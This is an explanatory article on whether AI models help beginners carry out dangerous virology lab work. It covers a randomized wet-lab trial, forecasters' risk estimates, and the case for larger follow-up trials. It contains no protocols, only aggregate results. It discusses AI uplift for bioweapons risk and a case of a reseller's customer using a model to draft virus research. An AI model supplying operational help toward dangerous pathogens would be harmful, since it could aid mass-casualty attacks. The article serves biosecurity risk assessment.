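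Only 4 of the 77 people with AI finished all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within the range of chance. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and succeeded about six days sooner. They also did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62 times.

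### The case that practical skill is the bottleneck

The models in the trial could supply far more biological knowledge than the participants had. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a commentary by one of the trial's researchers (METR, 2026). If lack of knowledge had been the main obstacle, access to such models should have made a large difference.

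Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners with only the internet. In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show people how to handle cells. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI lost confidence that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

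The trial also removed obstacles that a real attacker would face. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one process. Chan and colleagues regard companies that make DNA to order as a useful place to stop misuse because the companies can check an order before making the DNA, though AI-designed sequences could make those checks less reliable.

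Planning exercises are weaker evidence for this view. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which beginners planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from Beam or from another model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave beginners material help. But the trial had too few participants to rule out a real benefit, one result was extreme, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

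### The case that the trial understates the danger

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing all three tasks. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it is poor evidence that there was no benefit.

Many participants also used AI badly. Four in ten of those with access never uploaded a picture, although a model could have looked at a photograph of their cells. The models, now more than a year old, often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current ones. Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis arguing that other researchers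 have overstated how much of a barrier the need for hands-on knowledge is.

Beginners may be the wrong people to study. Anthropic's five biology cases from 2026 involved working scientists, some with access to high-security laboratories. In one case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude to draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour. In another, Anthropic's safeguards kept a researcher on its weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and much of the work could lead to medicines. But they already had the practical skill that the beginners lacked, so AI could save them time on everything else.

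The two cases are partly about different people. A lack of practical skill probably held back most beginners in 2025. A trained scientist with a laboratory is more likely to lack the intention to cause harm than the skill, and no trial of beginners can measure scientists' intentions.

### How much the result should change the risk

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results. The median prediction was that 27% of the people with AI would finish, about five times the actual share.

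The forecasters also estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. After the 65 who answered a second survey learned the results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. For an outbreak costing $1 trillion, even a fall of 0.1 percentage points lowers the expected cost by $1 billion, more than all ransomware payments in 2025.

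Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters to estimate the risk if a later trial found that 25% of people with AI finished, compared with 5% without it. The median estimate rose to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success led them to slightly more than double their estimate, which suggests that they expected intent, materials and organisation to keep limiting attackers.

### Trials that could decide between the two views

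The obvious next step is to repeat the trial with current models and more people. If 6.6% of beginners finish without AI, researchers would need about 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that AI had doubled the rate. Hong and colleagues had 76 and 77. METR's commentary suggests running such trials about twice a year. It puts the cost of this one at $1.9 million, but says that finding people able to run the trials is a bigger obstacle than money. Reflection is in the early stages of its own laboratory trials.

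Researchers also need to test trained biologists and teams, which METR expects in its commentary to be much harder than testing beginners. If beginners still fail with 2026 models while trained people finish much faster, AI is mainly adding to what professionals can already do. If beginners start finishing several times as often, AI has begun to replace practical skill, and many more people could attempt an attack.

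Laboratory trials cannot measure how many people want to cause an outbreak or could get the materials. That evidence has to come from investigations of failed plots, which can show whether the plotters gave up because they lacked knowledge, skill, supplies or people they could trust.
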